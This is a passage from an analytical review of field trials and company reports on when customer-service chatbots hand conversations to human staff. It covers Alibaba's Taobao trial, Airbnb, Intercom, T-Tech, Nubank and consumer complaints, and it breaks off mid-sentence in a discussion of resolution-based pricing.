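The bot took only standard problems, which made up 5.8 percent of all chats. More than half of these problems were about payments. Supervising workers watched the bot handle them and handled all other chats themselves, while control workers handled both kinds from start to finish. Control customers may also have met a bot, because before the trial a simpler, rule-based chatbot sorted every inquiry and passed on what it could not resolve. The trial therefore compares a worker alone with a language-model bot that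 has a worker standing by.

Alibaba ran two algorithms that could trigger an immediate handoff to the supervising worker. One monitored sentiment, flagging frustration and doubts about who or what was replying. The other looked for customers who changed their request or whose problem turned out to fall outside the standard categories. Workers could also take over without an alert.

Wang and colleagues measured how each group's results changed after 15 August and subtracted one change from the other. They reported the changes in duration on a log scale, and the table shows them as percentages.

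| Chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | −15% | +2.3 points* | −0.41 |
| Other problems | −2% | +0.2 points* | +0.09 |
| All chats | −3% | +0.3 points* | +0.06* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

These are the trial's most reliable results, because workers were randomly assigned to supervise the bot. Customers with standard problems got faster service but liked it less. It is less clear whether the bot also left more of their problems unsolved. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in repeat contact runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points, so the effect may be larger than the "limited" one Wang and colleagues describe. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

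### Four kinds of chat

To see what the handoffs contributed, Wang and colleagues sorted the bot's chats by how they ended. They paired each one with a control worker's chat that had a similar problem category, a first message of similar tone and urgency, and a customer and worker with similar histories. This left 11,069 pairs.

| Type of chat | Number | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
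| Technical handoff | 4,879 (44%) | +21% | +0.4 points* | −0.01* |
| Anger-triggered handoff | 954 (9%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker-initiated handoff | 1,362 (12%) | +10% | −3.2 points* | −0.52 |
| No handoff | 3,874 (35%) | −48% | −0.6 points* | −0.86 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The containment rate was only 35 percent, even though Alibaba had chosen problems it expected the bot to solve. Most handoffs were technical, and workers handled those well. Customers spent about a fifth longer in the chat than they would have with a worker from the start, but they rated the service the same and were no more likely to come back.

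Anger-triggered handoffs went much worse. An increase of 50 percent would lengthen an average Taobao chat from about eight minutes to nearly twelve. More customers also returned with the same problem. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, the chats took only slightly longer than their matched controls. Repeat contact may have fallen, but ratings still dropped by half a point.

Customers whose chats were never handed off rated the service almost as badly as the angry customers did, and there were four times as many of them. When each type is weighted by its number of chats, chats without a handoff account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings, and anger-triggered handoffs account for less than a fifth. Even if staff had handled every angry chat perfectly, they would have recovered only a small part of that loss.

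Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the bot's style of communication, because customers in these chats contacted Taobao again no more often than those served by a worker. That is plausible, but some of the chats may also have been missed handoffs. Most of the frustrated callers in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study did not complain or swear, and a sentiment monitor could easily overlook such customers on Taobao. Some of them may have given up without contacting Taobao again, which would keep repeat contact low.

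### Would the angry chats have gone badly anyway?

Alibaba randomised workers but not handoffs. The anger group consisted of chats in which the customer became angry partway through. The first messages in these chats showed little sign of that anger, averaging 1.73 on a 1-to-5 scale of negative feeling, slightly milder than the technical group's 1.84. The matched control chats started the same way, but they must include many customers who never became angry.

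A made-up example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose neither the bot nor the handoff affects ratings, and one customer in ten gets angry whoever replies, perhaps because company policy forbids the refund they want. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and the others give 3.6. The anger group then averages 2, while its controls, only a tenth of whom are angry, average 3.44. The comparison still shows a loss of 1.44 points, more than the 0.93 on Taobao.

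Part of the 0.93-point loss may come from the bot's mistakes, part from the late handoff and part from problems that would have made the customer angry with anyone. The matching cannot separate these causes, so the figure does not measure how badly workers failed to rescue angry customers.

This doubt has little effect on the other results. Random assignment made the customers in the two groups alike overall, so if selection makes the anger group look worse than it should, it makes the remaining chats look better by the same total amount. Because the anger group is small, the true loss in the other chats would be only about 0.09 points greater on average, even if selection explained the whole 0.93.

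Selection probably has the opposite effect on chats without a handoff. The algorithms detected no reason for the worker to step in, and the worker saw none either, so these chats should have higher ratings than their controls. But their ratings were 0.86 points lower, which is good evidence that many customers disliked dealing with the bot even when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

The ratings are also limited because customers rated only about one chat in six. The anger comparison uses 446 rated chats, including controls, and the worker-initiated comparison uses 418. Angry customers were probably also more likely to rate their chats. Customers rated 23 percent of chats in the anger comparison, compared with 15 to 17 percent in the other three comparisons. If customers in the control group rated chats at the usual rate of 17 percent, about 30 percent of the angry customers gave a rating.

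Taobao recorded repeat contact for every chat, so the six-point rise in the anger group is not a result of who chose to respond. The rise still depends on which customers were in that group, because a customer who wants a forbidden refund is likely to try again whether a bot or a person first refused it.

### Late and early handoffs

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the groups to timing. Anger-triggered handoffs tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's messages had become clearly negative. Technical and worker-initiated handoffs came much earlier, when the customer's mood was still moderate.

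The study measured the timing of each handoff as a share of the chat's final length, which could mislead, because a handoff looks late if the chat ends soon afterward. But the averages imply that anger-triggered handoffs did come later. They came after roughly seven rounds of messages between the bot and the customer, compared with about four before a worker stepped in and three before a technical handoff.

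They conclude from this that people should intervene early. The repeat-contact results support that conclusion, since the gap between anger-triggered and worker-initiated handoffs is nine points, too large to put down to chance. The ratings support it less strongly, because a gap as large as the one between these two groups would appear by chance about one time in nine, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors.

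The technical handoffs also complicate the argument. Workers joined both these and the worker-initiated chats early, yet ratings held steady after technical handoffs and fell by half a point in the worker-initiated chats. Joining early was evidently not enough to protect ratings, and the reason for the handoff seems to matter as well, perhaps because a customer who has only changed the subject has less reason to be unhappy than one the bot failed to help.

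Workers also chose which chats to take over. They may have picked chats they thought they could save, which would make early intervention look more effective than it is, or chats already going wrong, which would make it look less effective. Wang and colleagues read the chat records and found both technical and emotional problems among the worker-initiated handoffs, but Alibaba's data do not label these problems.

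A direct test of timing would vary when the handoff happens while keeping the reason for it the same. Alibaba could delay the handoff by two rounds for a random half of the chats that the sentiment monitor flags. To test earlier handoffs, it could lower the anger threshold for a random group of customers and count how many more conversations reach staff needlessly. That count matters because every detector tested on recorded conversations made errors in identifying mild frustration.

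Waiting for customers to get angry may be the wrong approach. In the *Time to Transfer* chats, repetition predicted the handoff point better than emotion did. A trigger that counts failed attempts could fire earlier, at about the point where Taobao's workers chose to step in. The trial had no such trigger, so it cannot show whether one would have worked.

### How hard the workers tried

The timing of the handoff may also affect the worker. Wang and colleagues used a language model to score what workers wrote after taking over, and took the other measures from the chat logs.

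| After the handoff | Technical | Worker-initiated | Anger-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Rounds with the worker | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Worker's share of all rounds | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 18.7 s | 21.0 s |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Proactive workers | 58% | 57% | 44% |
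| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

They interpret these figures as a sign that workers gave up on angry customers. They attribute this to learned helplessness, the passivity of people who have come to believe that their actions make no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around, so they put in less effort.

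The evidence for this is mixed. The largest gap is in the worker's share of all rounds, which was lower with angry customers mainly because the bot had been talking for longer before the worker arrived. Workers spent nearly as many rounds with angry customers as with others, so this gap doesn't measure effort. The differences in rounds, and in delay compared with technical handoffs, are small enough to be due to chance. The drop of about one message is probably real but modest.

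The gap in proactivity is more persuasive. The language model classified 44 percent of workers in the anger group as proactive, for example for explaining or following up without being asked, compared with 57 or 58 percent in the other groups. The scores agreed well with human judgments (kappa of 0.90 on a sample of 500 chats).

Even so, a lower score does not necessarily mean that workers were less willing to help. By the time a worker joined an angry chat, the bot had often asked the obvious questions and offered the standard solution, so the worker had less to ask or propose. Some customers may also have left soon after the handoff, and short exchanges would score lower because the researchers had told the language model to score cautiously when a chat contained little evidence. Learned helplessness concerns what workers believed about their chances of success, and the logs record only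 what they wrote.

Pay may also be part of the explanation. For problems that only workers handled, Alibaba multiplied pay per chat by a quality bonus. For standard problems, it paid by the number of chats, whether or not the bot took part. A worker who spent ten minutes winning back an angry customer apparently earned no more than one who closed the chat quickly. The same pay rule applied to every type of handoff, so it does not explain why angry customers got less. But it gave workers little reason to persist in the hardest chats, and workers with a quality bonus might behave differently.

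In their laboratory work, Kagan and colleagues assumed that an agent who takes over from a bot has as much to do as one who starts from the beginning. In the same Taobao table, workers needed about five rounds after a handoff, while the average chat on the platform took 7.2. The bot's attempt may have saved the worker some effort even where it took more of the customer's time. This is weak evidence, because standard problems are simpler than average and might need fewer rounds anyway.

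### Who should take the angry customers

Alibaba could assign some workers only to supervise the bot. These specialists would probably notice trouble sooner than workers who also answer their own chats. Lu objects that they would face frustrated customers all day, and suggests giving them extra training, incentives and recognition. Wang and colleagues add that specialists would gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems.

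Keeping the two jobs together had an unexpected benefit in the trial. Workers who supervised the bot did slightly better on the chats it never touched, with ratings up by 0.09 points. They switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other chats during each one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bot freed some of the workers' attention, which they gave to customers with harder problems. But a worker absorbed in a hard case is less likely to notice that another customer is losing patience with the bot.

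For Taobao as a whole, the small gain on many chats roughly offset the large loss on a few. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would start to fall once the bot handled more than about 18 percent of chats. That figure is only a guide, because the benefit to other customers might grow as the bot took over more work. Still, a result found when a bot handles 6 percent of a company's chats may not hold when it handles half.

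### Suspicion that outlasts the bot

After a handoff, customers may not believe that they have reached a person. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found this in a year-long field experiment with 138 human agents at a meal-delivery company. The company gave the agents a tool that suggested replies, which they could send, change or ignore. Agents got the tool at different times, starting in January 2021, until all of them had it. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that the experiment covered 256,934 conversations and that neither an agent's experience nor their earlier speed predicted when they got the tool.

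Agents with the tool replied 22 percent faster, and their customers' messages became more positive by the end of the conversation. The exception was customers who had first dealt with a chatbot that failed. When the human who took over answered very fast, they suspected they were still talking to software. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a longer delay before the human's replies helped rebuild trust and improved these customers' mood.

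This makes one of the Taobao measures harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues treat slower replies in angry chats as a sign that workers had lost interest, because the workers did not use the extra time to write more. But after a bot failure, a slower reply may sometimes be better. The difference on Taobao was only a second or two, so it probably had little effect either way.

The experiment does not establish whether companies should slow their staff down on purpose. Zhang and Narayandas randomised when agents received the tool, not how long they waited before replying, and an agent who takes longer may also write a more thoughtful answer. Speed was probably not the only sign of a bot, since many of the agents' messages were stock phrases that a bot could have written, such as thanks for getting in touch followed by a request for a phone number. The researchers also propose telling the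 customer that a person is replying and that the AI only makes suggestions. Unlike a deliberate delay, this would not make customers wait or hide its purpose from them.

The agents also used a slightly smaller share of the tool's suggestions, by about 1.8 percentage points, when the chatbot had failed to understand a customer. They may have trusted the tool less after seeing another machine fail, or they may have expected the customer to dislike anything that sounded automated. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

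Better replies helped least when customers were repeating an earlier complaint. Agents with the tool answered these complaints faster and gave more information, but the customers' mood barely improved. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because the company had opened a new fulfilment centre. The agent explained the cause and offered credit, but the customer replied that this was not a solution. Handing such a customer to a person achieves little unless that person can get the underlying fault fixed. Some of Taobao's angry chats may have been of this kind, which would help explain why so many of those customers came back.

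### Misheard callers

A phone bot can mishear the caller and fail before it has tried to solve the problem. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecom company that replaced its touch-tone menus with a bot that understood speech. At first, callers spent longer in the automated system and asked for a person more often, but both effects faded, while complaints fell and stayed lower.

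An earlier version of the study, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service* (2020), reported no significant overall rise in demand for human staff. Both versions reported that when the bot misheard callers, more of them asked for a person and more complained.

The errors may not have caused the whole increase, because they were not random. The bot is more likely to mishear a caller with a complicated request, a strong accent or a noisy line, and that caller might have wanted a person anyway. The finding still helps explain why the triggers overlap in practice, since a request for a person can result from failures that the bot has not counted. A company that responds by asking for more details may be giving the bot another chance to mishear.

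This finding also complicates using handoff requests to measure a bot's quality. Requests rose when the new phone system arrived, but complaints fell. A company that tracked only requests in the first weeks might have switched the system off, even though customers went on to complain less.

### A person who takes over after six days

All these comparisons are weakened because the chats that reach a person are not typical. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a lender that had an AI system phone borrowers who had missed a payment, then replaced it with human callers six days after the due date. The switch did not depend on how the earlier calls had gone, so the human callers did not get only the angriest borrowers. The study used a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff.

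The AI was much less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to pay. People who took over from the AI closed much of the gap, but not all. A year later, borrowers who had first heard from the AI had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment than borrowers whom people had called from the start. They were also more likely to miss later payments. Choi and colleagues point to the AI's weaker ability to get promises that borrowers feel bound to keep.

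This is cleaner evidence than the results from Taobao's anger group that bringing in a person later may not fully make up for a poor start. However, it comes from a series of separate calls, not the transfer of a live conversation. Repayment also measures success for the lender. A borrower who resists pressure from a machine has not necessarily received worse service, whereas a Taobao customer who returns with the same problem probably has.

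The debt study followed people for much longer than the others. A gap that had mostly closed within weeks was still measurable after a year. On Taobao, Wang and colleagues counted repeat contacts for seven days, and by then Alibaba had also given the bot to the control group's workers, so nobody knows whether the customers who left angry in August later bought less.

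## Company trials of redesigned handoff systems

Alibaba tested a new bot. Airbnb and Intercom each rebuilt the part of an existing bot that triggers handoffs, then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. The companies' own employees reported the results.

### How Airbnb separated the decision from the reply

Airbnb's earlier assistant used one model both to make decisions and to write replies. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a model can write a reply saying that a human agent can help, even if it hasn't decided to route the user to one.

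In the new design, a handoff is a tool call, a structured command that a model sends to other software. The system deals with each message in this order:

1. Safety checks screen the message, and software translates it if necessary.
2. A large model, the orchestrator, chooses tools. It can look up a reservation, search the help articles, start a handoff or ask for a reply, and it has at most three steps.
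3. If it calls the handoff tool, the system records the decision with a code for the reason.
4. If a reply is needed, a smaller model, which cannot start a handoff, writes it from a fixed set of fields, which include the task, the permitted sources and the permitted actions.
5. Final checks compare the reply with those fields before the user sees it.

The final checks are strictest for action cards, which are buttons that let a user do things such as cancel a booking. Each card has an ID, and the software blocks any card the orchestrator did not select. The share of replies that referred to a nonexistent action fell from 2.14 percent in the old assistant to zero in the new one. A promise that a person will be in touch is ordinary text with no ID to check, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often one still gets past the checks.

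Logging also makes errors easier to trace. If a user reaches staff needlessly, Airbnb can see whether the orchestrator chose the handoff and what reason it recorded. Intercom now gives its customers similar information in a report that lists the reason for each of Fin's handoffs and the rule or procedure behind it.

### Safety topics bypass the main model

Airbnb handles the most sensitive topics outside the orchestrator. Separate detectors check for safety problems, inappropriate content and attempts to manipulate the assistant. When one is triggered, fixed code overrides the orchestrator and sends the user to a person. Identity checks also go straight to staff. If the orchestrator fails, for example by sending an invalid command, a backup writes a cautious reply, but it cannot override the safety routing.

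Airbnb tuned the safety detector for recall, accepting needless handoffs so that it would miss fewer dangerous cases. The company keeps the thresholds secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how many cases the detector still misses. A missed case goes to the orchestrator like any other message. Zhao and colleagues mention that guests with a safety-related problem getting into a property may need a person even when a help article covers the subject.

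The bot in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* also keeps its handoff rules in ordinary code outside the language model, but the paper's evaluation does not cover handoffs. Intercom advises businesses to use a data rule instead of a plain-language instruction wherever the data allow, because the rule behaves more predictably.

### Airbnb's replay of real messages

Airbnb first ran real requests through both the old and new systems but showed users only the old system's replies. Because both systems received the same messages, the test isolates differences in their decisions, but it cannot show how users would have responded to the new system's replies.

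On about 1,000 messages, 97.3 percent of the new system's handoff decisions were correct, compared with 96.3 percent for the old one. This difference of about ten messages could be chance. The new system still transferred nearly all the users whom the old one had transferred immediately. The larger change was that, in about 3 percent of all traffic, the old assistant offered to transfer the user to a person and the new one answered without offering.

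| Subject of the dropped offers | Share |
|---|---|
| Technical error | 29.3% |
| Changing or cancelling a booking | 17.0% |
| Check-in or access | 12.9% |
| Payment or billing | 12.2% |
| Host not responding | 8.8% |
| Other | 19.8% |

Zhao and colleagues describe these cases as resolved without a handoff, but a replay cannot show that they were, because no user received the new answer. About one in eight of the cases involved check-in or access, where a missed handoff could leave a guest outside at night.

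The new replies were also correct slightly less often (91.7 versus 92.6 percent) and more repetitive. Reviewers read 1,173 of the new system's conversations and found that missing a reason to hand over to staff was among the most common errors. One development version failed an internal risk check, and Airbnb held back its wider release.

### What the live test shows about missed handoffs

The A/B test began with 1,328 users on the old assistant and 1,346 on the new one.

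| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that began an immediate handoff | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offered a handoff | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Actual handoffs to staff | 8.56% | 8.20% |

The falls in the first two rows are too large to be due to chance. Handoffs in the third row held steady, which Zhao and colleagues treat as evidence that the new assistant did not prevent people who needed staff from reaching them. The argument has some force, since blocking many users should have visibly reduced handoffs.

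But the total number of handoffs does not show how many of the users handed over needed a person. Suppose the old assistant hands over 86 users in 1,000, of whom 60 need a person, and the new one hands over 82, of whom 50 do. The total falls by only four, while the number of missed handoffs rises by ten.

The test was also too small to show that the total handoff rate held steady. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error for it. If the rate counts users, a rough calculation puts the change between a fall of 2.5 percentage points and a rise of 1.7. A fall of 2.5 points would reduce handoffs by more than a quarter.

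It is also odd that immediate handoffs fell by almost half while actual handoffs barely moved. This may be partly because the first two rows count replies, so a user who receives three offers in one conversation adds three to the count but reaches staff at most once. The first row also leaves out transfers by the safety detectors. Few of the old assistant's offers may also have led to actual handoffs. That would be surprising, since most customers at Intercom accept an offer, unless many of Airbnb's offers were the empty promises that the redesign was meant to stop. A breakdown of actual handoffs by route would settle the matter, and Airbnb's reason codes should make one possible.

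Offers also fell in longer runs, but total handoffs may not have held steady. In a week with about 9,000 replies in each group, offers fell from 9.4 to 2.0 percent. Over seven weeks and about 139,000 sessions per group, the share of problems users solved without staff rose by about 1.8 points, well below the uncertain 5.1-point rise in the early test. A combined escalation measure fell by about 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues do not define this measure, but if it counts actual handoffs, they did not hold steady.

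A test this size is too small to evaluate how the system handles rare emergencies. Apart from general safety, each sensitive topic came up in far fewer than one in 1,000 messages, so the week with 9,000 replies would have included fewer than nine cases per group. An Airbnb team reviews flagged conversations afterwards and contacts users, which may repair some missed handoffs, but Airbnb has not published how many the team finds.

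Zhao and colleagues say offers fell 74 percent because handoff became a separate tool. That percentage matches the live test, which compared two whole systems that also differed in their prompts and training. The new assistant was faster too. In English-language sessions, the slowest tenth of replies took more than 7.3 seconds, down from 9.4. Some users may have asked for a person less often because they waited less.

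### Intercom's three-way router

*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes the router that determines whether Fin answers, offers to transfer the customer to a person, or transfers them immediately. The choice is based on the conversation and the business's plain-language rules. For example, if a rule says staff should handle questions about specific orders and a customer asks about order 12345, the router transfers the customer and cites that rule.

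The first version used a general-purpose language model. Fixed limits kept it from making two offers in a row or transferring a customer on the first message unless a rule allowed it. This version worked well but was slow, and Intercom had little control over its thresholds. The company then trained smaller models on 100,000 examples in several languages, labeled with the first model's decisions. The smaller models reached 97 percent accuracy.

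The next version was an encoder, a type of model that classifies text without writing any. It reached 98 percent on English conversations without business rules. But by then 75 percent of Fin's traffic involved such rules, so the final version also had to read and cite them.

That version uses an encoder called ModernBERT, which turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. Three small classifiers use these numbers. One chooses among the three actions, and another picks one of eight reasons, such as anger or a request. The third averages the numbers for the words of each rule and calculates

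P(rule applies) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the average, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The router scores each rule separately, so it can cite more than one. Intercom trained all three classifiers together on four million examples by adding up their errors, so that learning to recognise a reason could also improve the choice of action.

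On Intercom's test set, the final router chose the right action 97.4 percent of the time and the right reason 97 percent. In use, it handles about 90 percent of cases, with reported accuracy above 98 percent. The remaining 10 percent, mostly very long or complex conversations, go to a large language model. Yarullin gives no accuracy for that group, so the 98 percent figure excludes many of the cases most likely to go wrong.

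### What Intercom's accuracy and test leave out

Accuracy measured against a language model's labels can hide errors that both models make. Yarullin does not say where the labels for the four million examples came from, but a related Intercom classifier had this problem. Ribeiro (2025), in *Was that helpful?*, trained ModernBERT to recognise whether customers were satisfied with an answer, using labels from Fin's language model. Its F1 score for negative feedback was 0.92 against those labels, but only 0.77 against a different language model's judgements of 5,000 examples. Fin's language model also scored 0.77 against those judgements. ModernBERT had learned to reproduce the labels it was trained on, including their errors.

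Intercom also didn't publish the shares of conversations in which the right action was to answer, offer or transfer. Without those shares, 98 percent accuracy doesn't rule out that the router missed many of the customers who needed a person, for the reason given in the discussion of recorded conversations. Yarullin writes that refined thresholds reduced missed handoffs, but gives no rate before or after. Intercom still advertises the router with the 98 percent figure.

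In the A/B test, Fin's resolution rate rose by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.01). The router also decided half a second faster than the language model, and the cost per resolution fell by about 3 percent. Yarullin does not report how many conversations the test included or how much the resolution rate rose. On a service as busy as Fin, even a tiny improvement could be statistically significant, so the result shows that the rate rose but not whether customers would notice.

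Intercom also had a direct financial interest in the outcome, as Ribeiro acknowledges. It charged for each resolution, and a resolution can include a customer who gave up. Confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says the answer helped, also rose significantly, so the gain did not come only from customers giving up. The share of the gain that came from confirmed resolutions is unknown.

After the trial, Intercom began charging for handoffs scripted as the end of a procedure (*From resolutions to outcomes*, 2026), so the incentive has changed.

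Intercom also changed how it calculates the resolution rate. Its *Update to Fin performance metrics* excludes conversations in which Fin had no chance to answer, for instance because a rule sent them straight to staff. In its example, Fin is active in 750 conversations, has a chance to answer in 500, and resolves 250. The new definition raises the rate from 33 to 50 percent with no additional resolutions. If a new rule sent another 100 conversations that Fin could not have resolved to staff before Fin replied, the rate would rise to 62.5 percent, still with 250 resolutions. The new rate measures Fin's answers fairly, but it doesn't show whether the router sends the right conversations to staff. Intercom recalculated its figures only as far back as October 2025, so they do not cover the trial Yarullin reported that September.

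### T-Tech tests a second model as the judge

In addition to the customer-facing bot described earlier, T-Tech has tested a system that works inside its support staff's software. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on records of what staff clicked and wrote. The model then suggested the next step, which staff accepted or corrected. A second model, the critic, learned from these choices to estimate whether staff would accept a given step.

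In live use, the system sends a message or takes another important step only if the critic's score passes a threshold. Otherwise a staff member does that step and the system continues from there. The customer may never notice. This resembles Fin's "Ask for input" setting more than a full handoff, but it raises the same question of when a person should step in.

The critic, a separate model trained on staff decisions, identified acceptable steps more reliably than the first model's own confidence did. In tests on past cases, 74.7 percent of the steps the critic approved were acceptable, compared with 70.8 percent when the system relied on the first model's confidence. Both methods approved about the same share of the acceptable steps. A company that hands off conversations when the model's confidence is low can therefore improve its trigger by training a critic, though the gain here was modest.

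Those decisions are imperfect labels. Annotators who reviewed samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions estimated that 37 percent had been acceptable. Staff had often rejected these because they preferred a softer tone or an optional check. A critic trained on such rejections will sometimes call for a person unnecessarily. However, a fifth of the rejections came when the model suggested closing a conversation and the employee continued it.

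T-Tech ran three A/B tests, assigning customers at random.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Staff time per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff alone → new system | 15,500 | 227 → 139 seconds |
| Scripted bot → new system | 77,000 | 125 → 105 seconds |
| Staff confirm the final step → system can finish alone | 17,000 | 188 → 150 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant. Evaluators scored the quality of each conversation from 0 to 100 without knowing which system had handled it, and their scores did not change significantly in any test. The third test is especially useful because it changes only one point at which a person has to step in. It suggests that requiring approval at the end of every case took up staff time without measurably improving quality.

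In the first test, the new system completed 45 percent of sessions without staff. That share includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, because a session counts as automated after a time limit and any later message starts a new one. The staff-time measure is less prone to this problem because it adds up the time staff spent on each customer, so a customer who came back during the test and needed an employee would have raised it.

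### A frustration trigger at Nubank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes bots at the digital bank Nubank, including one that answers questions about card delivery. Its first version could only search help articles and transfer customers. Later versions could track parcels, detect frustration and hand over early, and order a replacement card without involving staff.

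The best version raised a satisfaction score by 37 points compared with the first version, and the share of customers served without staff by 29 points. The improvements were introduced together, so nobody can tell how much the frustration trigger contributed. The ability to replace a card may explain much of the gain, since it removed the need for a handoff in the most common type of case.

Nubank scores satisfaction separately for the bot and for staff. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases or frustrated customers to people and leaving the bot with the easier ones. More frequent handoffs alone do not explain the bot's better score, because the share served without staff also rose. Staff still scored 10 points higher than the bot, but the two scores are not directly comparable because staff also get the customers the bot could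 not help.

### Comparing the four companies' measures

| Company | Main live result | Missing from the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Fewer offers and immediate handoffs | Missed handoffs, handoffs by route |
| Intercom | Higher resolution rate | Size of the gain, class mix, handoff rate |
| T-Tech | Less staff time, similar quality | Missed and needless handoffs |
| Nubank | Higher satisfaction, more self-service | Effect of the frustration trigger alone |

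Airbnb, T-Tech and Nubank run these systems for their own customers, so they save staff time when a bot handles a conversation alone but also deal with the consequences when it fails. Intercom sells its system, so much of the harm from failures falls on the businesses that buy it. Results can still be correct when a company has a commercial interest in them, but that interest makes the choice of measure important, and resolution rate has some of the same weaknesses as containment.

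T-Tech's blind review comes closest to measuring whether the customer received good service. Its scoring form has entries for failing to escalate a case and for transferring one incorrectly, so T-Tech could publish separate estimates of missed and needless handoffs from conversations its evaluators have already read.

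## Complaints, business reversals and laws about reaching a person

The companies' own trials provide little evidence about customers who needed a person and never reached one, but regulators hear from some of those customers directly. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, which drew partly on complaints it had received. The agency estimated that 37 percent of Americans had used a bank's bot in 2022. It described customers stuck in loops of repetitive answers, unable to reach a member of staff. It also warned that a bank may fail in its legal duty to investigate a disputed transaction if its bot does not recognise that the customer is disputing it.

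Many of those bots followed fixed scripts, so the report is now mostly of historical interest. But a more fluent bot can still fail to recognise a dispute, which is the same kind of silent failure as AT&T's wrong-task calls.

### Loops, empty queues and staff who cannot help

New York City's consumer agency proposed a rule on automated customer service in October 2026 and invited public comments. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) retells one comment from a pharmacy customer. The pharmacy had called to ask for information it needed to fill a prescription, and the customer had to shout at an AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave that information. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the customer could only go to the pharmacy or give up on the prescription. The customer wanted a voicemail box, not a live conversation.

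None of the five triggers fits this case well. The bot needed to take a message and get it to the right person, not answer a hard question. Handing the conversation to a busy pharmacist might have been a poor use of staff time.

Other customers get past the bot and into a queue, but still don't get help. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a bill on access to human service, quotes a coalition of labour unions describing hours on hold and calls that end without a resolution. A company's records may still show a successful transfer, because the bot did send the customer to the queue.

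Reaching a person may not be enough either, if that person has no authority to correct a charge or approve a refund. The meal-delivery customer who kept getting the wrong orders reached an agent, but the agent could only explain the cause and offer credit. CalChamber (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposing the same bill, similarly points out that a customer may need a fraud, technical or language specialist, and that the first available agent may only be able to transfer the call again.

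These accounts show what missed handoffs look like, but not how common they are. The committee's analysis opens by stating that everybody hates chatbots. It supports this with opinion surveys, including one in which 70 percent of Americans called automated phone systems frustrating, but gives no count of complaints or failed handoffs. The Communications Workers of America, the union that sponsored the bill, has an interest in keeping customer-service jobs. New York's proposal cites research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and a Columbia Law School centre, according to the group's own announcement, *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026).

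Even a full count of complaints would be hard to interpret. Suppose two banks each leave 1,000 customers stuck with a bot. One bank's bot gives a link to the complaints department, and 50 customers use it. The other gives no link, and only five customers complain. The second bank gets a tenth as many complaints despite treating its customers worse. Complaints also come mostly from people with the time and persistence to write. Few customers will complain that they reached a person too easily, so a regulator who relies on complaints will see missed handoffs but almost no needless ones.

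Complaints, like recorded conversations, also do not show that a person would have solved the problem. They are most useful for finding faults that a company's own measures overlook, such as the missing voicemail box. To learn how often a fault occurs, the company has to check a random sample of all its conversations.

### Why containment rises when customers give up

Companies often judge a bot by its containment rate. Brinsa criticizes this measure because it counts as a success any customer who gets a response, closes the chat and never asks for an agent. If a company makes it harder to ask for a person, and 100 customers in every 1,000 who would have reached staff now give up, its containment rate rises even though the bot has not solved any more problems.

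| Per 1,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the bot | 500 | 500 |
| Reached a person | 300 | 200 |
| Gave up | 200 | 300 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |

The bot has not improved. At the costs used earlier, 6 for a worker's time and 24 for a failure, the company saves 600 on staff and loses 2,400 through the extra failures, assuming staff would have solved those customers' problems. The saving shows up at once in the support budget, but the loss comes later and is spread over refunds, complaints and customers who leave, so the support manager may never see it.

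Containment can also rise for good reasons, as it did at T-Tech, and repeat contact only partly separates the two cases.

In *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that companies automate the tasks they do not care about doing well, and that most large firms do not intend customer service to serve customers. Some companies may well make help hard to reach on purpose, but the table shows that it can happen without anyone intending it. A manager who sincerely wants a better bot and measures it by containment will see the figure improve after a change that drives customers away.

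Payment by resolution, as at Intercom, can create a similar incentive for the vendor, because a customer who gives up can count as resolved. Let f be the fee, p the chance that the bot's answer is right, and g the share of customers who leave quietly after a wrong answer. If every customer with a right answer also leaves, the vendor's expected income from keeping the conversation is

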